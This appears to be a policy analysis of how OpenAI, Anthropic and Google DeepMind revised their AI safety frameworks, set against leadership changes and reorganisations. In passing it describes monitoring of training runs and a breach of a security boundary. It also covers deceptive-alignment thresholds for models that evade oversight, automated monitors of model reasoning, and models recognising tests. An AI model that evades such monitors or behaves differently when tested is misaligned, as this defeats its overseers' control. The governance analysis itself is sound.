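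OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol could use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff from the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

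OpenAI had therefore become stricter without revising the framework, so comparing published versions would not show the change. But an internal practice is easier to drop than a published rule, and outsiders might never know if OpenAI stopped paging staff after an alert.

OpenAI published further rules on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that it should have a documented safety argument before it continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a colleague must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, a head or vice-president of research, and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

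This veto would be a large gain for the head of safety, who has no vote under the Preparedness Framework. It also suggests that OpenAI did not simply weaken its safety leaders when it put them under research in July. But OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines, and a head of safety who reports to the vice-president of research and safety may find it awkward to veto a run that the vice-president wants. OpenAI added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", which could mean the next Preparedness Framework or another document.

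A third version of the Preparedness Framework had apparently not appeared by early December, though the evidence for this is stronger up to mid-November than after it. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards in research, internal use and release. The new framework was supposed to cover roughly the same subjects, but OpenAI presented this publication as an explanation of its practices. By 5 December version 2 had been in place for 599 days, compared with 484 days for the beta.

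### Thirty-nine days

OpenAI announced its plan for the framework 39 days after the report of the July reorganisation. The reorganisation might have made this plan possible. Heidecke was leaving, the Preparedness work had several owners, and a single executive now ran research and safety, so people less attached to version 2 could have decided to replace it. They would have had enough time to decide that a new policy was needed, though little time to write it.

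There is little evidence for this beyond the timing. Neither Heidecke nor Scandinaro is known to have opposed a rewrite, and the chief executive could have overruled them if they had. If one of them had been holding up a finished draft, OpenAI could have published it soon after July, but in August it announced only that it intended to rewrite the framework.

The break-in and Astra's abilities explain the announcement better, since any head of safety would have had to respond to them that month. OpenAI opened its post with both. The break-in had revealed the gaps OpenAI wanted to close in monitoring, isolation and safeguards during training. Astra made an update urgent because OpenAI had planned to specify its safeguards for Critical models before it had such a model. The announcement came 11 days after the Astra notice.

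OpenAI had another motive for speaking publicly on 18 August. The story about the Preparedness team was in the press by 17 August, and promising a better framework was a convenient reply. That may have influenced the timing, but it can't explain the new safeguards, because OpenAI had already paused some of its work on Astra and extended its monitoring by 7 August. Axios reported that OpenAI told reporters the changes were part of a general tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

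The reorganisation and the incident may also be connected. If the break-in came before 10 July, it could have hastened Heidecke's exit or the merger with research. Even if it came later, it could have contributed to the changes in Preparedness at the end of the month. The test results that led to the Astra notice came too late to have caused any of these changes, although OpenAI may already have had a good idea of how capable the model would be.

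The new text, once published, should help explain the revision more than the 39 days do. Rules for training and a list of safeguards for Critical models would be consistent with a response to the break-in and Astra. The reorganisation would be a more likely influence if OpenAI also moved decisions from the Safety Advisory Group to the vice-president of research and safety, or dropped duties that Heidecke's staff used to carry out.

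## Why did Anthropic revise its policy most often with few changes of leader?

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, while OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework once. In its biggest revision, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop developing models it could not make safe enough. Mrinank Sharma, who headed its safeguards research team, had resigned 15 days earlier. But work on the revision had begun about a year before he left, and the executive in charge of the policy publicly defended the change.

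Anthropic's revision count is high partly because the company gives a new version number even to small edits, including a change to one footnote in May 2025. Early versions of the policy also contained precise rules about test schedules and kinds of attacker, which go out of date faster than general ones. Four of the eight revisions came in the 134 days after the February 2026 rewrite, mostly to fix the new text.

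### Nine versions in three years

| Version | Effective date | Days since the last version | Main changes | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First edition | Not a revision |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | New threshold for AI research; new reports on capabilities and safeguards; less frequent tests; more general rules | Mixed |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New weapons threshold; two AI research thresholds instead of one; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
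| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Security standard no longer covers skilled insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite; no commitment to pause; new roadmaps and risk reports | Mixed, with a major loosening |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer AI research threshold; reminder that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Clarifying, arguably looser |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews | Stricter |
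| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed |

No later version was known by early December 2026.

Anthropic built the first two generations of the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as it later explained, safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

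Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development. It also required reports on what each model could do and how well the safeguards worked. But Anthropic weakened its rule on models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. Such a model would automatically have needed stronger safeguards under version 1.0, but now it only had to undergo more tests while Anthropic sped up its preparations. Anthropic also allowed six months of improvements to a model between full rounds of testing, up from three.

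Some of these edits changed rules that Anthropic had not fully kept. On the day it released version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to leave the required safety margin, under which a model should still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly dropped promises it had reportedly not kept, but Anthropic had published its lapses itself.

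The two revisions of spring 2025 came just before Anthropic first needed its ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated in May. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Under version 2.2, the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated ones working under a foreign state's control. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick for bypassing the safeguards than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

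This is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic made it in the month it first had to meet the standard. No safety leader is known to have left the company that spring. The nearest known leadership change was in October 2024, 167 days before version 2.1 and 211 days before version 2.2.

### What version 3.0 replaced

At the start of version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment and reorganised almost everything else.

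| Clause | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without adequate safeguards | Pause training and release | Pause only in certain competitive situations | Looser |
| Protection against theft by states | Required at later thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry | Looser |
| Existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse | Required, with an exception for careless rivals | Required whatever rivals do | Stricter |
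| Models able to do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that it has controlled the risk of misalignment | No separate threshold | Looser |
| Sabotage by models in sensitive settings | No separate category | Anthropic must report on abilities, monitoring and risk | Stricter |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered | Looser |
| Reports | Capabilities and safeguards | Overall risk, every three to six months, including some internal models | Stricter |
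| Safety goals | No roadmap | Public roadmap of goals, without hard commitments | Stricter |

Anthropic now sets out two lists of safeguards. One is the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other is a set of more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic supports but won't promise to follow alone.

The two lists differ most on models that could automate AI research. Under the industry recommendations, a developer should be able to make a strong case that no group of users, however well resourced, could use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe, and that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not either. Anthropic plans to fund unconventional security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, test its models' alignment, and publish what it finds.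 These steps would help, but Anthropic could complete all of them without meeting the recommended standard.

If Anthropic had a model that dramatically accelerated AI research and could not protect it from a foreign intelligence service, version 2.2 of its policy would have required it to stop until it could, unless it used the exception for careless rivals. Version 3.0 allows it to continue if it publishes a report on the danger and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

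Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level of capability can make such an argument. Anthropic must then match their overall protection before it goes ahead.

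Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic most. If Anthropic is level with one careful competitor and one careless one, it has no duty to delay, because it has no lead and not all of its competitors are safe. It also has no duty to delay if it is uncertain about its competitors, because it would need strong evidence about work they keep secret. Under a weaker promise, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match a better protection adopted by a single competitor if it could do so at similar cost, but it need not delay anything.

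The reports and the roadmap are supposed to make up for some of this. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, and lists weaknesses in that argument. One is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A promise to pause would not have given outsiders that kind of detail.

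Some early evidence also suggests that the roadmap motivates work. One of its goals was to build an internal method that found at least as many ways around the biological and chemical safeguards as Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company was only moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027, but it finished on 6 October 2026. Anthropic set this goal and judged whether it had met it, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

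### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

In the policy's introduction, Anthropic gave competition as the main reason. It argued that if one company stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

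In its announcement, Anthropic put more weight on problems with the old rules. It had expected that reaching a threshold would be a clear moment to warn governments and other companies. But once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and it couldn't show from those tests that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models had also come out by the time such studies finished.

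Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security able to stop the most capable states was not currently possible. The company could have kept its old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

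Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. He added that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

These reasons are compatible, but they don't all support the same conclusion. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to write better thresholds or act earlier, but not by themselves a reason to drop the consequence of crossing a threshold. Only the argument about competitors supports that, and it depends on the belief that a careful company does more good near the front of the race than by stopping. That belief may be right, but Anthropic's large commercial interest in it makes outside scrutiny more important.

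Anthropic's models had also begun to approach a threshold in the old rules. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If a model had crossed that threshold, the rules would have required Anthropic to make a public case that it had controlled the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement.

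### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning a promise that people had relied on. Some said employees had told them the policy bound the company to stop when its models became too dangerous, and that other people had made career decisions because of it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied that he had heard few specific examples of such assurances. He had never expected a voluntary pause to be the policy's main benefit, and wished the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

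Anthropic's defenders can point to an exception in earlier versions of its policy. Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

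The exception is therefore a good defence of the policy as it stood in 2025, but a poor defence of the 2023 promise. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote that made its commitment much more conditional, but it kept describing the policy as a public commitment not to proceed. Williams and Freund think many people took the pause to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. On the evidence, Anthropic broke the promise that much of its audience thought it had made. It probably did not break the policy's written terms, because it changed the rule before any model had triggered a pause.

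Williams and Freund's view of version 3.0 was rather negative at first but improved as they studied it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible alarm, while a report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies the release will get much less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own frameworks and cite Anthropic, without copying its reports or roadmap.

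On the other hand, they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they point out that the company didn't lower any existing protection. They thought that keeping the promise and then using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much danger its models added. They preferred an honest change to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staff or funding for its safety goals, or board approval before it released its most capable models.

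Their argument for honesty is persuasive about why Anthropic should not have left in place a promise it expected to break, but it is less help in judging whether Anthropic should have been willing to honor that promise.

### Repairs to the new text

In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified the AI research threshold. Under version 3.0, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI improves.

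Doubling the rate of progress can require much more than doubling the speed of researchers. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of improvement in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81 times. Researchers who worked twice as fast might fall well short of that, because they would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Anthropic called the edit a clarification, but anyone who had read the old sentence as referring to researchers' speed would see a threshold that had become harder to reach.

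Version 3.2 partly addressed the complaint that Anthropic was grading its own work. Version 3.0 had required an outside review only when a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed information that readers needed to judge the risk. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Version 3.2 is the only one of the eight revisions that clearly made the policy stricter, and it came 64 days after the most controversial one.

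In version 3.3, Anthropic redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model had to give significant help to a capable team, and the weapon had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Now the model has to replace the expertise of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, but the weapon only has to be capable of about as much damage as COVID-19. The change is mixed because the threshold covers less powerful weapons but requires a more capable model.

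In version 3.4, Anthropic revisited the threshold for AI research and decided that a model would not cross it merely by keeping progress going when it would otherwise have slowed. Suppose AI had been improving ninefold a year, a chip shortage would have cut this to threefold, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold improvement equals two successive threefold improvements, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect a runaway acceleration, and progress in this example is steady.

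Anthropic also stopped giving completely unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. The company had grown and had more secrets to protect, but fewer employees can now check whether a public report leaves out something important. In return, Anthropic must tell the public when it has redacted something.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in existing ones. The day before, it had judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. The two findings are compatible because version 3.4 counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

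The determination came 259 days after Anthropic dropped the pause. Under the old rules, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have called for protection against theft by states. Under version 3.4, the consequences are less clear. Anthropic must get an outside review of reports on models that have themselves crossed the threshold, so a finding about future models may not trigger a review. Its promise to delay covers models it will develop "imminently", but only if no competitor is close.

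Anthropic is still interested in slowing AI down. In a roadmap dated 19 October 2026, it planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework sounds more like a proposal for governments than a new limit on Anthropic itself.

### Who came and went

| Date | Event | Safety leadership change? | Nearest revision afterwards |
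|---|---|---|---|
| After 16 May 2024 | Jan Leike joins from OpenAI to lead alignment research | Yes | 2.0, within 152 days |
| 15 October 2024 | Kaplan replaces Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | 2.0, announced together |
| January 2025 | Karnofsky joins full-time to work on the policy | No | 2.1, 59–89 days |
| By 3 February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro leaves for OpenAI | Unclear | 3.0, about 21 days |
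| Early February 2026 | Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur leave | No | 3.0, about three weeks |
| 9 February 2026 | Sharma leaves | Yes | 3.0, 15 days |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation | No | None known |

Kaplan succeeded McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, in the post with the most formal influence over the policy's text. According to AI Productivity's summary of the version 2.0 announcement, McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, and Anthropic was also hiring a head of responsible scaling to run the policy day to day. Anthropic announced the handover and the revision together, so neither clearly came first. They were most likely parts of one plan, because version 2.0 also expanded the post's duties. McCandlish still held the post while Anthropic was preparing version 2.0, so any loosening in it can't simply be a result of his leaving.

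Leike's arrival is also weak evidence of influence on the policy. He joined between one day and five months before version 2.0, and he had publicly argued at OpenAI for more attention to safety. But version 2.0 loosened some rules and tightened others, and no clause is known to be his.

Sharma's resignation attracted far more attention than either. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, the letter he shared with colleagues, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, not only from AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and in the organisation, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

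Sharma didn't offer specifics, NDTV (2026) noted. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its policy, name a model it should have held back or link his decision to a coming revision. In passages VKTR quoted, he said he wanted to act fully in line with his integrity, explore questions that felt essential to him, and write. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* reports that he felt lucky to have worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on one of the first AI safety cases.

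The Decoder took the letter as a suggestion that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. The sentence about pressure can be read that way, but Sharma wrote nothing so definite. People online blamed the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 a few days earlier, though nothing in the letter supports this. Sharma may well have known about version 3.0 and disliked it. If so, the revision contributed to his departure rather than resulting from it.

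### A year of drafting

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the policy as his main job, and began pushing for what became version 3.0 that February. Anthropic published the revision 15 days after Sharma resigned, but Karnofsky had begun working on it 346 to 373 days before the resignation.

Despite the early start, Anthropic may not have settled every clause. It was still adjusting related documents in February 2026, and it dated the wording of its roadmap goal on red-teaming to 19 February, ten days after Sharma's last day. A departure could therefore have affected the final details. It is much less likely that Anthropic decided to replace its whole approach, wrote the new policy, consulted the Trust and got the board's approval, all in 15 days.

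The revision's contents don't suggest that Sharma's departure led to it either. If he had been resisting a looser policy, the revision might have weakened protections in his own field. But Anthropic kept its protections against biological and chemical misuse, which he had helped to develop, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. The closest thing to evidence of a link is that Anthropic dropped the required case about misalignment, which resembles the safety case he had worked on. Sharma also had no formal power to stop a revision, and Kaplan is not known to have been replaced as Responsible Scaling Officer.

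Anthropic therefore loosened its central commitment without first losing the person best placed to object. This counts against the idea that a framework stays strict as long as the same senior people oversee it, and suggests that people who know a policy well may be the first to want to change it. Kaplan had been in the job for 16 months and supported the change. Karnofsky, who had helped to invent this kind of policy with METR in 2023, concluded that parts of it were doing harm.

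The comparison with OpenAI shows that a company can loosen its framework without a departure of that kind, but a departure could still make loosening more likely elsewhere. It also shows why a short lag, like the one between Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move and OpenAI's April 2025 revision, is weak evidence that a change of leader caused a revision when drafting was already under way.

### How low was the turnover?

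Anthropic's safety leadership was fairly stable. It had three clear changes in almost three years, or four if the handover counts as both a departure and an appointment. Only one was a resignation. OpenAI had at least eight changes in the eleven months before April 2025.

If every departure were counted, not just changes of safety leader, there would be a cluster just before version 3.0. Scandinaro, Mehta, Neyshabur and Sharma all left, or had their exits reported, within about two weeks in early 2026. Mehta worked in research and development, and Neyshabur was an AI scientist. NDTV reported that they had left to start something new, and neither is known to have led safety work. Scandinaro went on to a senior safety post at OpenAI, but that doesn't establish that he had led a team at Anthropic.

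The strict definition also leaves out Karnofsky, who probably did more to change the policy than anyone who left. He joined as an adviser and isn't known to have headed a team, so his appointment doesn't count. His arrival is the personnel change at Anthropic most clearly connected to the loosening, and counting only departures would miss it under any definition.

Low turnover is also a poor measure of agreement. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 over what he considered unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate AI. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that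 the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger was still at Anthropic when he wrote this, so a list of leadership changes would not record his disagreement.

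## How did Google DeepMind's safety reorganisations line up with its framework versions?

Google DeepMind published its safety framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Google made its main safety reorganisations before the first version and after the latest one, with no known safety reorganisation in the months just before any of the three revisions. The people in charge also changed little. Anca Dragan and Helen King helped introduce both the first version and the September 2025 revision.

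When a safety leader resigns, the company loses that person's knowledge and objections, usually on a date that outsiders can find. After a reorganisation, the same people may run the same tests, but they answer to a different executive, who may set tighter deadlines or side with the product teams more often. This could affect a framework as much as a resignation would, but it attracts less attention because nobody has left or written a farewell letter.

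Reorganisations are also hard to date. Demis Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August 2026. But *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites an engineer there who said the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from him for a while. Hassabis also wrote to staff that the Gemini models, Google's main AI models, had been in good hands with his successor and other leaders "for a while". That date is therefore the latest possible one for the change, and the earliest is unknown.

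| Reorganisation | Date | Next framework version | Days until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind | 20 April 2023 | 1.0 | 393 |
| Google splits its Responsible Innovation team | January 2024 | 1.0 | 107–137 |
| Google DeepMind forms its AI Safety and Alignment organisation | About February 2024 | 1.0 | About 78–106 |
| Google moves Responsible AI teams into DeepMind | 18 April 2024 | 1.0 | 29 |
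| The Gemini app team joins DeepMind | October 2024 | 2.0 | 96–126 |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu takes over from Hassabis | 5 August 2026 | None known | – |
| The responsibility team leaves DeepMind | Early September 2026 | None known | – |

### From the merger to the first version

Google created Google DeepMind by merging DeepMind with Brain, an AI group inside Google Research. Fortune (2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep up in the AI race, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it would significantly accelerate progress. DeepMind's safety researchers now worked for the group that would build Google's main commercial models, so they had more to influence but also faced more commercial pressure.

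In January 2024 Jen Gennai suddenly left her role as leader of Google's Responsible Innovation team, which she had founded and which checked the company's projects against its AI principles. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, Google then moved 90 percent of the team's roughly 30 members to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and left the rest where they were. Apparently nobody lost their job. Gennai's departure and the reorganisation are not counted here as safety leadership changes because the team did not work mainly on the dangers that the framework would later cover.

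The AI Safety and Alignment organisation, which Dragan leads, clearly belongs in the count. February 2024 is the least certain of the dates before the first framework.

On 18 April 2024 Pichai announced that Google would move the Responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. The Decoder's *Google's AI consolidation continues as DeepMind takes the reins on generative models* reported that the transferred teams would play a larger role in developing new models. Pichai's stated aim was accurate, trustworthy and transparent products. That is broader than preventing catastrophes, so the transfer is a borderline case of a safety reorganisation.

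Google DeepMind published its framework 29 days later. The transfer is unlikely to have shaped it, because most of the work must have come earlier. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that a Frontier Safety Team had coordinated the effort. That team had already developed tests, tried them on Google's best models and described them in a research paper.

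### What each version changed

The dates in the table below match Google DeepMind's own list of versions. The count of three revisions excludes the company's March 2025 correction of a web link, which changed no commitments.

| | 1.0, 17 May 2024 | 2.0, 4 February 2025 | 3.0, 22 September 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Autonomy, biosecurity, hacking, AI research | No separate autonomy category; biosecurity widened to CBRN weapons | One hacking level instead of two; vaguer AI research level | New lower levels for CBRN weapons and for stealth |
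| Security against theft | Tiers, not yet matched to capability levels | A recommended tier for each capability level | Same tiers | Higher tier for misuse risks |
| Deployment | Tiers of safeguards | Approved safety case before general release | Safety case before any outside release, and before some internal use | Different test for internal use; possible exemption for small trials |
| Misalignment | Not the main focus | Two exploratory levels | Same levels, "illustrative only" | Lower level has consequences; higher level gone |
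| Manipulation | Not covered | Not covered | Exploratory level | Same level, more security |
| Coding | First edition | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale, which ranks security by how capable a thief it should stop. It recommended level 2 for models that could help with weapons or hacking, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that fully automate it. It said the whole industry would have to adopt level 4 together. It also required a safety case for every model that reached a capability level, and a company body had to approve the case before general release.

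The new section on deceptive alignment dealt with AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. It set out two levels. A model reaches the lower one when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of control. Google DeepMind proposed using an automated monitor to read such a model's written reasoning. The monitor would not be enough at the higher level, for which the company had no remedy yet.

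These changes made version 2.0 stricter, but two others loosened it. Google DeepMind removed the autonomy category, arguing that the misalignment section covered most of the danger and that the remaining misuse risk needed no special safeguards at release. It also warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other companies adopted similar ones, a condition absent from the 2024 announcement. In the same month, as Nolan reports, Google removed a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms from its AI Principles, which are separate from the safety framework.

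In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3.0 as Google DeepMind's most comprehensive approach yet. The framework now required a safety case before any external release of a model that had reached a capability level, rather than only before general release. For models at the AI research levels, it also required one before large-scale use inside Google. Google DeepMind promised to update the framework at least once a year.

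The announcement did not mention several deletions. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind had written that it might put deployment or further development "on hold" if adequate safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 has no equivalent sentence, though the old one was much weaker than Anthropic's old commitment to pause because it did not commit the company to stopping. Google DeepMind also dropped the hacking level for models that could cheaply automate whole attacks on poorly defended organisations. Under version 3.0, such a model reaches a hacking level only if it adds to the expected harm from high-impact attacks on a severe scale.

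The AI research threshold became vaguer. In version 2.0, a model reached it by substantially speeding up AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. Version 3.0 gives no figure and refers only to "historical rates". If the pace of AI progress doubled by 2027 and again by 2029, someone who counted 2027 as history might consider the second doubling ordinary. Anthropic kept a fixed comparison period in its own threshold, which makes that threshold harder to move by accident.

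A change to the security rules could matter just as much. Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind could adjust its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Under version 3.0, it can do so if the comparable public models simply have weaker security. The company may also accept a lower security level if it matches that of other models with similar abilities. If a Google model called for level 3 but every rival with a similar model had only level 2, Google could stay at level 2 and still judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI's clause about rivals, by contrast, requires a public acknowledgement.

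The most noticeable changes in version 3.1 make it stricter. Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe, so that it would start assessing and reducing risks earlier. It also raised the recommended security for misuse risks to "level 2+", with measures such as background checks and dedicated teams to guard against malicious insiders. Anthropic had narrowed its own protection against insiders 11 months earlier.

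Google DeepMind also made version 3.1 stricter by deleting the words "for example". Under version 3.0, it would accept the risk of a dangerous model "if, for example," certain conditions held, which left room for other justifications. Under version 3.1, those conditions have to hold.

Other edits in version 3.1 loosened the rules. Previously, an updated model needed a new risk assessment if it had meaningful new abilities. Now it needs one only if Google DeepMind also believes those abilities could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. When a model sets off an early warning, the company may now respond by moving the warning threshold if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. The company also replaced its promise to update the framework every year with a promise to review it. The change log in version 3.1 doesn't list any of these edits.

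Google DeepMind now requires approval for "high-risk" internal use instead of "large-scale" internal use, which makes the rule stricter in some cases and possibly looser in others. A small team that let a model build Google's security systems would now need approval, but thousands of employees using the same model to summarise meetings might not.

The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the revision a meaningful improvement but objected that the two CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", with no explanation of the boundary between them. The boundary matters because only a model at the severe level needs a safety case.

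### Manipulation and persuasion

Google DeepMind began tracking harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, 160 days after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The company must have an approved safety case before it releases such a model outside Google.

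Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar doubts about the evidence but made different decisions. Google DeepMind called its threshold exploratory and the research "nascent", and OpenAI had also doubted that it could measure the danger well enough. But Google DeepMind included the danger and warned that the threshold might change substantially. This seems better for a danger that a company can't yet measure but might have to deal with before release, because someone at least has to keep testing for it if there is a provisional threshold.

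OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore revised their frameworks in different directions on the same danger in the same year. Safety leadership had changed far less at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI, but that may not explain Google DeepMind's stricter choice. The same Google DeepMind leaders also introduced a version that dropped a hacking level and the sentence about putting development on hold. Anthropic's leadership had also been fairly stable when the company gave up its commitment to pause.

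### Could a reorganisation have shaped a version?

Of Google DeepMind's reorganisations, the creation of the AI Safety and Alignment organisation is the most likely to have influenced the framework. The first version dealt mainly with people misusing models. The next, released about a year after Google DeepMind created the organisation, added a section on misaligned models. Dragan was among the leaders responsible for version 2.0, according to Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah was one of its five main developers. A new organisation with its own head could have given such researchers more say over the text.

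But DeepMind had employed alignment researchers for years, so they might have written the same section without a new organisation. The organisation may explain why misalignment entered the framework, but it does not easily explain why the rules later became weaker and then stronger. In version 3.0, with Dragan still in charge of alignment, Google DeepMind called the misalignment section illustrative and no longer described the automated monitor as effective, only as a possible safeguard. In version 3.1, the company required regular risk assessments for models at the lower level.

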